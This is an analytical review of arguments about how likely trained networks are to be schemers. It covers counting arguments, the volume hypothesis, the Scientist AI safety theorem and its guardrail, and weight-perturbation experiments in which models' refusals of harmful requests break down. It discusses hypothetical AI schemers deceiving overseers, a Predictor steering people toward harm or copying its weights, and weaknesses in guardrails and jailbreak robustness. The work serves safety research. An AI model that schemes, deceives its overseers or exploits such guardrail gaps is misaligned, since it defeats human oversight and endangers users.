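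Defenders of counting arguments reply that one should count weight settings instead of functions or goals. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out that simpler functions correspond to more weight settings. Counting by weights can therefore predict that networks generalise, so the parody, which predicts overfitting, no longer works. Another commenter argues that counting and simplicity are two views of the same thing. A short specification leaves many bits free, and if training does not fix the part that determines the goal, whatever happens to be there becomes the goal. The parody is also weaker because a capable schemer, unlike an overfitting network, gives the right answers on new data of the same kind as the training data, so generalising to such data is no evidence against scheming.

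One critic asks what counting the possible goals adds to the argument if simpler goals get more weight. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, one can be confident that its bias is near 0.6, even though almost every possible value is wrong. The same critic cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which a video-game agent was trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The agent learned to go right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted the new data. A defender replies that this agent was far too simple to scheme, and that for a capable schemer every goal fits the training data, so extra examples wouldn't rule goals out in the same way.

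The dispute continued in the comments on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*. One commenter imagined listing every possible weight setting of an enormous transformer and argued that only a tiny share of the superintelligent ones would be friendly. The post's author accepted this as a more reasonable starting point than counting goals, but suggested that only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, and natural selection produces legs anyway.

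The disagreement can be written as a ratio. Let V_S and V_H be the shares of the loss band that schemers and honest models occupy under the initialisation distribution, and let E_S and E_H be the factors by which training raises or lowers those shares. Then

Pr[schemer] / Pr[honest] = (V_S / V_H) · (E_S / E_H).

Counting weight settings addresses only the first factor on the right side of the equation. A defender of the argument also has to show that training selects models roughly in proportion to volume, or at least that it doesn't favour honest models enough to outweigh their smaller numbers. Belrose and Pope's evidence shows that training doesn't select functions uniformly, but training could still select by volume, since that could also produce networks that generalise. To dismiss the argument, a critic has to show either that schemers occupy little volume or that training selects strongly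 against them.

### Does training select by volume?

According to the volume hypothesis, training succeeds because networks that generalise occupy far more of the low-loss region than networks that don't. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* formulates this as the claim that gradient descent is about as likely to reach a minimum with the observed test loss as random sampling of low-loss weights is. If the same held exactly for safety, E would be 1.

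Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues ran an early test in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual form of gradient descent, and it calculates each step from a small batch of examples. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers on 10,000 images to tell even from odd handwritten digits, stopping once it made no training errors. They then recorded how the network labelled 100 test images. Two networks that gave the same 100 labels counted as the same function, so there were about 10³⁰ possible functions. They repeated the training a million times and compared the results with a million random functions that fitted the same training data.

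The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under both SGD and random sampling, and their probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for random sampling. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with other optimisers, with images of clothing and with film reviews, and concluded that the architecture matters more than SGD for generalisation.

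The random functions came from a Gaussian process, a mathematical approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks, rather than from the actual network. The comparison also covers only common functions. About 2.3 per cent of the SGD runs ended at functions that never appeared in the random sample. Training could make a function a trillion times as likely, from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻⁸, and it would still be unlikely to appear in either sample. Functions this rare hardly matter for generalisation, but an argument that unsafe models are extremely rare depends on what training does to such functions.

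In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues sampled real networks directly. Their "guess and check" method draws every weight at random between −1 and 1 and keeps the network only if it classifies all the training images correctly. They applied it to LeNet, a small image classifier, with two classes of images and 2 to 32 training examples. More examples would have taken too much computation, because a random labelling gets 32 two-way choices right only once in about four billion attempts. Among networks with similar training loss, after a correction for the size of the weights, the sampled networks reached test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD. In their slides, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would do much better if networks were not grouped by loss, because most of the randomly found networks have higher loss.

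Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the starting weights had also lowered SGD's accuracy. Weights between −1 and 1 give such large outputs that the loss is already tiny once the network fits the data. The gradients then almost vanish, so training effectively stops early. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, Peleg and Hein reproduced the apparent tie between SGD (83.6 per cent accuracy) and random sampling (82.8 per cent). With a standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3 per cent, but random sampling did not improve, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network changes the size of its outputs but not its classifications.

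Peleg and Hein also started SGD from randomly found networks that already fitted the data, and it improved almost all of them. They conclude that the networks that generalise best occupy only a small part of the volume with no training errors. In this setting, training therefore produces a larger share of good networks than random sampling does within the same loss band. Making the networks wider improved SGD's results but left those of random sampling mostly unchanged. Making them deeper generally hurt random sampling and did not help SGD.

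These results all come from tiny training sets. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, note that an experiment by Yang and colleagues with much more data had favoured the volume hypothesis, and they tested sizes in between. Their networks have about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, so the "volume" of a set is the number of networks in it. They estimated these numbers with the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics, which takes a random walk through weight settings and penalises combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. The penalties needed to make the walk visit all combinations about equally often give an estimate of how many networks have each combination. Some runs took more than 600 hours.

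These are the test accuracies, in per cent, for the smallest network on handwritten digits. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among all networks with no training errors.

| Training images | Random | SGD | Gradient descent on all images at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 55.9 | 58.7 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 78.3 | 83.2 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 88.5 |

SGD's lead falls from 27.4 points to 6.7, and in most of Pakman and colleagues' other comparisons it also shrinks as the data grow. They see this as a way to reconcile the earlier results, with the optimiser mattering most when data are scarce and the architecture mattering more as data accumulate. But the lead doesn't disappear, and in relative terms it doesn't always shrink. In the table, random networks make 1.7 times as many errors as full gradient descent with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On images of clothing,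 the same ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4.

Pakman and colleagues found that networks concentrate more sharply around the most common accuracy when there is more data. A lead of a few points in accuracy can then put trained networks in a much rarer part of the loss band than it would with less data, so a smaller lead doesn't necessarily mean a smaller enrichment.

Theory also gives a mixed answer. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network, and proves that random sampling generalises worse than gradient descent when the width is large compared with the depth. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a more favourable result for ReLU networks with continuous weights. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d can explain the data, and we draw a large network of width W and depth D uniformly from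 all those that fit n training examples. Then, with high probability, its error rate is at most of the order of

w·d·W·D / n,

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The reason is that one can build the small network into the large one in an enormous number of ways, so its large-scale equivalents take up far more volume than networks that fit the examples and fail elsewhere. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, although the large network has about nine million weights. A version of the theorem allows for some corrupted labels.

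This theorem is about volume, and it doesn't show how closely the results of gradient descent track volume. It also measures errors only on inputs from the same source as the training data. A schemer that behaves well on all such inputs would count as a success, so the theorem doesn't establish whether honest models or schemers occupy more volume.

In principle, one could compare the volumes of particular trained models directly. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) tried to measure such volumes in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They start from a trained network, pick a random direction, and find how far the weights can move before the outputs change by more than a set amount. They then combine many of these distances into an estimate of the surrounding volume, weighted by the initialisation distribution. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million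 weights, they estimate the probability of drawing a network that behaves almost identically at one in 10^360,000,000.

This number is not the probability of drawing a good language model, since many networks with different outputs might be equally good. It also doesn't estimate an unsafe fraction. Comparing a schemer with an honest model would require the difference between two such exponents, and a 1 per cent error in either would shift the ratio by 3.6 million orders of magnitude. Errors that large are realistic because most of the volume lies along a few unusually long directions that random sampling misses. Scherlis and Belrose say the simplest form of their estimate is usually millions of orders of magnitude too low. They improve it by favouring directions in which the network appears less sensitive, but don't know how close the improved estimate is to the truth.

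Scherlis and Belrose's comparisons nevertheless broadly fit the volume hypothesis. A poisoned image classifier, trained to do badly on held-out data, had a smaller local volume than an ordinary one. They think training probably does not sample individual weight settings in exact proportion to volume and fit to the data. They find it more plausible that the probability of training ending in a given basin tracks the basin's volume, but they call for more research on every version of the hypothesis.

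They also hoped that local volume might help detect scheming. In a follow-up, EleutherAI, the research group where they did this work, tested it on models that other researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Random weight changes altered the misaligned models' behaviour slightly less on average than the aligned models' behaviour, but the measure distinguished the two groups poorly. In a separate test on detecting anomalous inputs, one score based on local volume had an AUROC of 0.38, which is worse than guessing, and another had 0.57, while the best alternative had 0.76. EleutherAI said it had no plans to continue the research, citing these results and earlier failures to learn about the biases of training from local volume.

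## The Scientist AI theorem and its assumptions

The Scientist AI is a proposed system that would make predictions without having goals of its own. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, is trying to build it. The safety argument appears in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). It claims that dangerous models are a tiny fraction of every loss band when training starts, and that training does not raise that fraction much. Like any rarity argument, it offers no protection against someone who changes the weights on purpose. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the argument addresses the risk that the system itself develops hidden goals, and does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the system.

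### The Predictor and its guardrail

The core of the system is the Predictor, a neural network that answers questions by estimating Q(y | x), the probability that a statement y is true given x. For example, y might be "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". The Predictor keeps no memory between questions.

Before training, software labels every record in the data as either a fact, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or a communication act, meaning that someone said something. For example, "The Earth is flat" enters the data only as a record that a certain source wrote it. The Predictor must estimate whether the claim is true as part of explaining why the source made it. This is supposed to let the Predictor learn from human text without adopting the writers' goals.

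The training target is the Bayesian posterior P_n, the probability that an ideal reasoner would give each statement after starting from a broad prior and seeing the n records in the data. The training loss J is zero only if Q matches P_n on every question, so Predictors in the same loss band disagree with the honest answers by about the same total amount.

Once the system is in use, a guardrail withholds risky answers. The developers first choose a harmful event H, such as the system copying its weights to an outside server. Before releasing an answer q, the software asks the Predictor how likely H is with and without the release. It compares the log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if

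logit Q(H | release q) − logit Q(H | release nothing) ≥ α.

The Predictor therefore judges its own answers, and it can cause serious harm only by repeatedly underestimating their risk. Write γ_Q for the Predictor together with its guardrail. The risk that remains over a whole deployment is

a_H(Q) = max{ 0, logit P_n(H | deploy γ_Q) − logit P_n(H | release nothing) }.

Q is dangerous if a_H(Q) exceeds A_safe, a limit chosen by the developers. For example, with a background probability of 1 in 10,000 for H and an A_safe of ln 2, a Predictor is dangerous if deploying it raises that probability above about 2 in 10,000. The dangerous Predictors make up the unsafe set in this argument.

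The definition uses the honest posterior P_n to measure risk, so it misses any hazard that P_n underestimates. Bengio and colleagues therefore separately assume guardrail adequacy, meaning that a_H(P_n) is at most A_safe. The guardrail rule does not guarantee this, because many small risks can add up. If α is 0.01 and each of a thousand answers raises the log-odds of H by just under 0.01, the odds could rise by a factor of about 22,000.

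*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* makes a related objection to an earlier harm bound from Bengio's group. It argues that the guarantee works only if the system's model of the world is adequate, and that nobody can ensure this without already having what the guarantee was supposed to provide. The 2026 paper also assumes that its prior includes a correct causal model of the world.

### Training that ignores consequences

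Consequence-invariant training is supposed to keep enrichment small. Informally, nothing in the loss, the update rule or the choice between saved versions may favour a Predictor because of the effects its answers would have. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. It also rules out picking the version that makes the fewest errors after release, since a Predictor can reduce its errors by making the world more predictable.

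The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Its training includes questions such as "what would the probability of Y be if your answer were q?", for several values of q. This removes the incentive to choose an answer that makes itself come true. However, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) says that evaluating such counterfactuals accurately is an open problem.

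The formal version of the rule uses symmetry. Let σ be a relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for every future coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats each Predictor Q and its relabelled version σQ alike:

Pr[ σQ_t | σQ_(t−1) ] = Pr[ Q_t | Q_(t−1) ].

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the symmetry with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, and published predictions can influence which way it moves. Swapping the labels "up" and "down" gives a mirror image of the same situation. A Predictor that respects this symmetry can't steer the number to +5 from both sides, because any pull towards +5 on one side comes with an equal pull towards −5 on the other. But it can steer the number to 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged. The symmetry therefore protects only against goals that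 some relabelling would change, and the paper does not analyse how many dangerous goals are of this kind.

The requirement applies to the training process, because a randomly initialised Predictor will almost certainly break the symmetry. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the formal condition is hard to test from a system's behaviour, and leave its exact relationship to the informal rule for future work.

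### The bound and its proof

Divide the possible losses into narrow bands of equal width. Let ν_0 be the distribution of Predictors at random initialisation and ν_t their distribution after t steps of training. R_shell is the largest dangerous fraction in any band at initialisation:

R_shell = sup over B of ν_0(dangerous | B),

where B ranges over the bands that have nonzero probability under ν_0. C_bad is a cap on enrichment. It is a finite number such that, at every step t and for every band B that training reaches,

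ν_t(dangerous | B) ≤ C_bad · ν_0(dangerous | B).

The theorem states that

ν_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad · R_shell.

This is Theorem 5.26 in the revised text of July 2026 and Theorem 5.24 in the version that early commentary cites. The proof averages over the bands:

ν_t(dangerous) = Σ_B ν_t(dangerous | B) · ν_t(B)

≤ Σ_B C_bad · ν_0(dangerous | B) · ν_t(B)

≤ C_bad · R_shell · Σ_B ν_t(B)

= C_bad · R_shell.

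The inequalities use the cap on enrichment and then the definition of R_shell, and the last step holds because the band probabilities sum to one.

The same inequality holds for any training method and any definition of danger, provided that such a cap exists, so the proof does not depend on honesty, Bayesian reasoning or consequence-invariance. Bengio and colleagues call the theorem algebraic once the cap is granted. They expect C_bad to be small because of consequence-invariance, and they give a separate geometric argument for a small R_shell.

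The bound can also be much too pessimistic, because it can multiply the largest dangerous fraction from one band by the largest enrichment from another. Suppose there are two bands. In the first, one Predictor in a thousand is dangerous, and training leaves this fraction unchanged. In the second, one in a billion is dangerous, and training multiplies the fraction by 10,000. At most one trained Predictor in a thousand is then dangerous, but C_bad · R_shell is 10, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

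### The intuition for rarity

Bengio's 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* explained the rarity claim with the board game Go. If about one move in a hundred is good and a player needs about a hundred good moves to win, random play wins with probability 0.01^100, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. A Predictor that secretly steered people towards a harmful outcome would likewise need a long series of well-chosen answers.

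In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users gradually, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical replies for each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1 per cent of the Predictors in a loss band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 errors is 0.01^10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this as an illustration and point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

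But the number is so small because the errors are assumed to be independent. Suppose instead that each error occurs when a normally distributed score is in its top 1 per cent, and that every pair of scores has the same correlation.

| Correlation between scores | Share of Predictors that make all 10,000 errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| 0.1 | about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁵ |
| 0.5 | about 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 1 | 10⁻² |

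Each individual error is equally common in every row. Testing the questions one at a time therefore can't tell these cases apart.

### The four terms in Appendix B

Appendix B of the paper bounds the dangerous fraction in each band separately, which avoids combining worst cases from different bands:

ν_t(dangerous | B) ≤ exp[ K_B(t) + K_B^μ + ln N_H(B) − d_B·Ψ_B ].

The sparsity exponent d_B·Ψ_B is the only term that makes the bound smaller. d_B is the effective number of dimensions in which Predictors in the band can vary, and Ψ_B is a positive rate. The appendix gives each Predictor a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly its errors match a given harmful pattern, and treats the Predictor as potentially dangerous if its score reaches a threshold. It assumes that, under a neutral reference distribution, a fraction of at most exp(−d_B·Ψ_B) of the Predictors in the band reach the threshold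 for that pattern.

N_H(B) is the number of error patterns that could cause the harm. Their total probability is at most N_H(B) times that of the most likely pattern, so the factor N_H(B) adds ln N_H(B) to the exponent. Even 10^100 patterns would add only about 230. Bengio and colleagues expect this term to grow with m_H, the number of independent errors that the harm requires, not with the much larger d_B.

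K_B^μ measures initialisation distortion. Real networks do not start from the neutral distribution, and exp(K_B^μ) bounds how much more often they start at a dangerous Predictor than they would under that distribution. The distortion can also help, because a network that initially answers close to 50 per cent on everything will seldom give the very low harm estimates needed to get a dangerous answer past the guardrail.

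K_B(t) measures feature localisation, the main effect of training within the band. An optimiser may favour some Predictors over others with the same loss because of their gradients, their errors on particular examples, the curvature of the loss around them or the optimiser's stored state. exp(K_B(t)) is the largest factor by which knowing these features could raise the probability that a Predictor is dangerous. For example, if one in a billion Predictors is dangerous overall, but one in a thousand of those with unusually small gradients is dangerous, then K_B(t) is at least ln(10⁶), or about 14.

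Consequence-invariance does not make K_B(t) zero. Bengio and colleagues expect K_B(t) to be of the order of m_H, because no feature directly labels a Predictor as dangerous and any connection between a feature and danger would have to be accidental. They add that the worst feature value overstates the risk, because the actual enrichment depends on how training reweights dangerous Predictors on average.

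### A worked example

Lemma B.5 calculates the sparsity exponent for the simplest possible shape. It assumes that the Predictors in a band are uniformly distributed over a sphere in d_B dimensions, and that harm depends on m_H fixed directions. The score v is the share of the squared deviation in those directions, and its average is m_H/d_B. With m_H = 100 and d_B = 10⁶, the average is 0.0001. Suppose a Predictor is dangerous if v reaches 0.01, a hundred times the average.

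The lemma, as printed, bounds the probability by

exp[ −(d_B/2) · D(v ‖ m_H/d_B) ],

where D(a ‖ b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

In this example D is about 0.0362, so the exponent is about −18,100 and the bound is about 10⁻⁷⁸⁶¹.

However, the printed formula has the arguments of D in the wrong order. For m_H = 2 and d_B = 100, the exact probability that v is at least 0.2 is 0.8^49, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, but the formula gives an upper bound of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is below the true value. The correct Chernoff bound, a standard limit on the probability of extreme values, uses D(m_H/d_B ‖ v). For the larger example, this makes D about 0.0095 and the bound about 10⁻²⁰⁶⁰. The correction changes the result by 5,800 orders of magnitude, but the fraction is still negligible.

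The choice of threshold matters much more. If danger begins at v = 0.0002, twice the average, the corrected bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Bengio and colleagues do not derive the threshold for any specific harm, and they acknowledge that they have not formally established that R_shell is small for specific scenarios.

The lemma also assumes that the loss penalises deviations equally in every direction. According to Remark B.4, the sparsity exponent can collapse if harmful deviations lie along flat directions of the loss. If the loss is k times less curved in the m_H harmful directions, a Predictor can deviate √k times as far in those directions for the same loss. The table keeps the other numbers from the example and assumes a uniform distribution after each direction is rescaled for its curvature.

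| How much flatter the harmful directions are (k) | Share of the band above the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | below 10⁻²⁰⁶⁰ |
| 10 | below 10⁻¹⁴⁷ |
| 50 | about 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 101 | about 48 per cent |
| 150 | more than 99 per cent |

Such a difference in curvature could easily arise. J is an average over training questions, so, other things being equal, its curvature for a given question is proportional to how often that question appears in training. If the critical questions appear 1/101 as often as the others, about half of the band is above the threshold. Bengio and colleagues require a minimum total weight in training for the safety-relevant questions, but this does not guarantee enough weight for the particular questions that a harmful plan depends on.

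### Low loss is almost unreachable at initialisation

R_shell describes randomly initialised networks, which almost never have low loss. A language model that gives equal probability to 128,000 possible tokens has a loss of about 11.8 nats per token, while trained models can have a loss below 3. Scherlis and Belrose estimated how unlikely a random draw is to reproduce even a small trained language model. Drawing any model with equally low loss is more likely, but still far too unlikely for random sampling to be practical.

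R_shell is still well defined, because a band needs only a nonzero probability under ν_0. But nobody can sample that band from ν_0 and count the dangerous Predictors. C_bad has the same problem, because it compares the dangerous fraction after training with the dangerous fraction in that band under ν_0.

This makes the argument depend mostly on the size of C_bad. If R_shell is 10⁻²⁰⁶⁰ and C_bad is 10²⁰⁵⁷, the bound on the risk is one in a thousand. A C_bad that large can't be ruled out on size alone, because training raises the probability of reaching low loss by much larger factors. But training directly optimizes for low loss and not for danger, so the comparison doesn't show that C_bad is large.

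Bengio and colleagues concede that neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice. They argue that C_bad should be small because training would need accidental information about where the dangerous Predictors are to favour them strongly. They also offer a fallback argument that does not use C_bad. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches P_n, so its remaining risk approaches that of P_n, which guardrail adequacy keeps within A_safe. This result holds only in the limit, so it gives no guarantee for a Predictor after any particular amount of training, including the one a developer deploys.

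### Enrichment without a signal about harm

Training can favour dangerous Predictors by favouring something they need, such as the ability to give coherent answers throughout a long deception. Suppose only one in 10^1,000 of the initial Predictors in a band is coherent, and all the dangerous ones are. If training selects coherent Predictors and is otherwise neutral, it multiplies the dangerous fraction by 10^1,000 without receiving any information about harm. In the worked example, the dangerous fraction would still be only about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁰. But a K_B(t) of about m_H = 100 would allow an enrichment of only about 10⁴³, so the expected scale of K_B(t) would be far too small.

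For example, a Go network trained only to predict the moves of strong players is never rewarded for winning, but it plays far better than chance. Bengio and colleagues address the general worry about imitation by separating facts from communication acts, so the Predictor learns what an expert would do without having to do it. That could prevent enrichment through imitation, but only if the separation persists through training, which the paper treats as an assumption to test.

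The bound also assumes that training reweights Predictors only through a chosen list of features, so the list has to include everything that affects the optimiser. Gradient descent depends on the exact weights, but if the list includes them, the features identify every dangerous Predictor, K_B(t) takes its largest possible value, and the bound is no longer below one. A shorter list can give a smaller K_B(t), but makes it harder to defend the assumption that training acts only through those features.

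### Questions are not weights

In Appendix B, each dimension of the full space corresponds to a question that the Predictor can answer, not to a weight. The paper takes d_B to be roughly one less than the number of questions, or smaller if the loss treats directions unequally. The sparsity exponent looks so strong because the number of questions is astronomically large.

A neural network's answers can't all vary independently. With ten billion weights, a network has at most ten billion independent ways to change its answers, however many questions there are. The effective number may be much smaller. If d_B in the worked example were 10,000 instead of a million, the average score would be 0.01, equal to the threshold, and the lemma would give no useful bound.

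If we keep the enormous d_B, K_B^μ must account for the difference between real networks and the neutral distribution. That difference could be very large if the neutral distribution covers every combination of answers, because a network can produce only a tiny fraction of them. The network might start at a dangerous Predictor far more often than it would under the neutral distribution, which could make K_B^μ as large as the sparsity exponent, or even infinite.

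Shared weights also make coordinated errors easier. If one internal signal for how dangerous an action looks contributes to all of a Predictor's harm estimates, weakening it could lower thousands of estimates at once, much as the highly correlated scores in the chatbot example produce many errors together. Similarly, in emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on one narrow task causes bad behaviour on many unrelated ones.

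Bengio and colleagues anticipate coordinated errors from several internal causes, including an optimiser hidden in the network and an excessive belief in a malicious agent. They argue that sustained harm still requires a particular pattern of errors, and that such patterns are rare in every band. But these patterns look rare largely because the errors are treated as independent, which they are not if they share a cause.

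They also argue that broad errors raise the loss and so tend to move a Predictor into another band. This reply is better if training includes many questions about harm, because a general fall in harm estimates then raises the loss substantially. But if the affected questions make up only 0.1 per cent of training, even a large error on each adds little to the average loss. The theorem also requires the dangerous fraction to be small in the higher band.

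Another reply is that deceptive answers would contradict one another, and the loss penalises a Predictor that answers paraphrases of a question differently or accepts a claim but rejects what follows from it. But a shared signal can lower the harm estimates for a question and all its paraphrases together, so the answers stay consistent. Detecting this error requires questions about harm whose correct answers are known.

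The proposed system also includes an Explainer, which suggests in ordinary language possible reasons for an answer so that the Predictor can assign probabilities to them. Bengio and colleagues argue that a hidden goal would either show up in these explanations or produce errors that the loss penalises. They acknowledge that a network might hold beliefs that the Explainer can't put into words.

### Testing the assumptions

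Remark 5.29 proposes a way to falsify the claim that R_shell is small. Researchers would initialise and train many Predictors independently to see which loss bands they occupy. They would then use red-teaming or adversarial search to look for dangerous Predictors in narrow bands, particularly where training tends to end. According to Bengio and colleagues, finding many in one band would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it.

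Finding many dangerous settings would not refute the claim that they are rare without an estimate of their share of the band. A network with ten billion 16-bit weights has about 10^48,000,000,000 possible settings, so a search could find a million dangerous ones even if their share of the band is below 10⁻²⁰⁶⁰.

Random sampling would miss fractions this small. Bengio and colleagues suggest methods from statistical physics that estimate how many states exist at each energy level, with loss in place of energy. Pakman and colleagues used such a method to count networks by accuracy, but only for networks far smaller than a language model. Bengio and colleagues also suggest stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient descent so that it explores many weight settings. But if it starts from a trained model and stays nearby, it samples that model's surroundings rather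 than the whole loss band at initialisation.

Feature localisation may be easier to investigate. Bengio and colleagues propose comparing Predictors with similar loss and checking whether their gradients, errors, curvature or optimiser state predict which ones are dangerous by some proxy measure. If these features were strongly predictive, that would be evidence that training could enrich the dangerous set. Finding no such relationship would be weaker evidence of safety, because the researchers might have chosen the wrong features or had too few dangerous examples.

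LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working Scientist AI products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). Researchers can already test the sparsity premise locally on existing language models, and one experiment tried this by randomly changing the LoRA weights of Llama-3.1-8B while keeping its loss nearly constant.

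## What random changes to the weights find

The simplest way to explore the region around a safe model is to add random noise to all its weights and test the result. The loss can rise, unlike when sampling from a single loss band, so some of the resulting models are unsafe and others are just broken. The experiments still show how far the weights can move in a typical direction before the model's refusals fail.

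### A flat region with a steep edge

Peng and colleagues tested LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna, four chat models with seven or eight billion weights each. They moved each model's weights along a random layer-normalised direction in 20 steps, from α = −0.5 to α = 0.5. At either end, the shift is half the length of each layer's weights. At every step, they measured the attack success rate on the same 80 harmful requests.

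Near the original model, the attack success rate hardly changed, but farther out it rose almost vertically. Peng and colleagues call the flat region a safety basin. All four models had one, though its depth and width varied, and the basin was wider for LLaMA2 with 13 billion weights than for the version with seven billion. By contrast, LLaMA2's exam scores in algebra, history and foreign policy changed gradually along one random direction, and one peak in the algebra score was at α = 0.2 rather than at the original model.

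To compare models, Peng and colleagues reduce each curve to a single number, VISAGE (short for "volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation"). If ASR(α) is the attack success rate in per cent at step α, then

VISAGE = average of [ 100 − ASR(α) ], over α between −0.5 and 0.5 with ASR(α) < 100.

A higher score means a safer neighbourhood. LLaMA3 scored 90.4, LLaMA2 85.3, Mistral 82.0 and Vicuna 77.4. Without noise, the four models seemed almost equally safe, each answering between 0.2 and 2.5 per cent of 520 harmful requests.

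Read literally, the condition ASR(α) < 100 makes VISAGE measure the basin's depth but not its width. Suppose two models refuse every request inside their basins and none outside, and one basin's edge is at 0.1 and the other's is at 0.4. Both models score 100, because the condition excludes every point beyond the edge. Without it, they would score 20 and 80. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest width as a separate measure for future work.

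Each score averages only three random directions. Peng and colleagues tried eight for LLaMA2 and found that three gave nearly the same average. Three may be enough to estimate a typical attack success rate, but they are far too few to detect rare unsafe models. Following three directions both ways gives six models at each distance. If all six were safe, and we treat them as independent draws, the unsafe fraction at that distance could still be as high as 39 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). The scores may also be less stable than they look. Vicuna's is 77.4 in one of the paper's tables and 73.3 in another, a larger difference than that between the scores of LLaMA2 and Mistral.

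The basin depends on the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request) as well as the weights. An older version of Mistral scored 74.1 with its default prompt and 20.8 with none. LLaMA2's prompt, which contains explicit safety instructions, raised the older Mistral's score to 85.7 but lowered the newer Mistral's from 82.0 to 73.7.

Adding noise to the weights can make a model safer. When Vicuna had no system prompt, some slightly perturbed copies refused more often than the original. Jailbreak prompts written to break LLaMA2 also worked less well on some of its perturbed copies. Peng and colleagues point out that attackers could respond by writing prompts that work on several perturbed copies.

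### Larger models and the 90 per cent figure

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models and more kinds of test, covering general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusals. They added Gaussian noise without scaling it to each layer. The Llama, Qwen and Mistral models they tested, with seven or eight billion weights, all had basins. Within a basin, the wording of answers often changed while the final answer stayed correct.

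Larger models had wider basins. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the smallest (0.5 billion weights) had no clear basin, and the largest (32 billion) had one nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's. The basin of a much smaller model also widened steadily during training. Easier tests tended to give wider basins.

A few random directions might not represent the rest, so Chen and colleagues ran a statistical test on Qwen2.5-7B. They report 100,000 trials and use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses the number of successes to calculate a confidence interval for the true success rate. They conclude with 99 per cent confidence that more than 90 per cent of directions leave the AdvBench score exactly unchanged at σ = 0.01, and more than 65 per cent at σ = 0.02.

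These noise scales are probably ten times too large. In the paper's table, the same model's coding score falls from 0.88 to 0.45 at a noise scale of 0.005 and to zero at 0.006, and its safety score stays exactly constant only up to 0.001. The description of the test also gives a range that ends at 0.003. If the decimal point is misplaced, the 90 per cent figure applies to σ = 0.001, where a typical random step has a length of about 84.

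At every scale, the test does not show that unsafe neighbours are rare. With 100,000 trials, the bound is within about a quarter of a percentage point of the observed share of directions that left the score unchanged. So if the bound was close to 90 per cent, nearly one direction in ten changed the score. Most of the models in those directions may still be safe, because one extra answer to a harmful request is enough to change the score.

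The same model's noise-averaged safety score of 0.9 does not show it either, because that score could mean that every perturbed model answers a tenth of the harmful requests, or that a tenth of the models answer all of them and the rest answer none.

### Why the unsafe fraction jumps

Nearly every random change that takes the weights beyond the edge of a basin produces a model that no longer refuses harmful requests. The fraction of a model's neighbours that are unsafe therefore rises from almost zero to almost one as the noise grows, and the figure is meaningful only at a stated distance from the original model.

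Nearly all directions can fail only if the boundary curves around the safe model. With a single flat boundary, the unsafe fraction is Φ(−h/σ), which approaches one half as σ grows but never exceeds it, because half of all directions lead away from the boundary.

The refusal margin offers a simple way to see how the jump could arise. Suppose the margin is 2 at the original model and its gradient has length 20, so that a directed step of about 0.1 removes the refusals. Suppose also that the margin curves very slightly downwards in billions of directions, so that noise of scale σ lowers its average to

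2 · [ 1 − (σ/0.004)² ].

Individual draws vary around this average with a standard deviation of 20σ.

| Noise scale σ | Average margin | Unsafe fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.88 | about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| 0.0039 | 0.10 | 10 per cent |
| 0.0041 | −0.10 | 89 per cent |
| 0.005 | −1.13 | practically 100 per cent |

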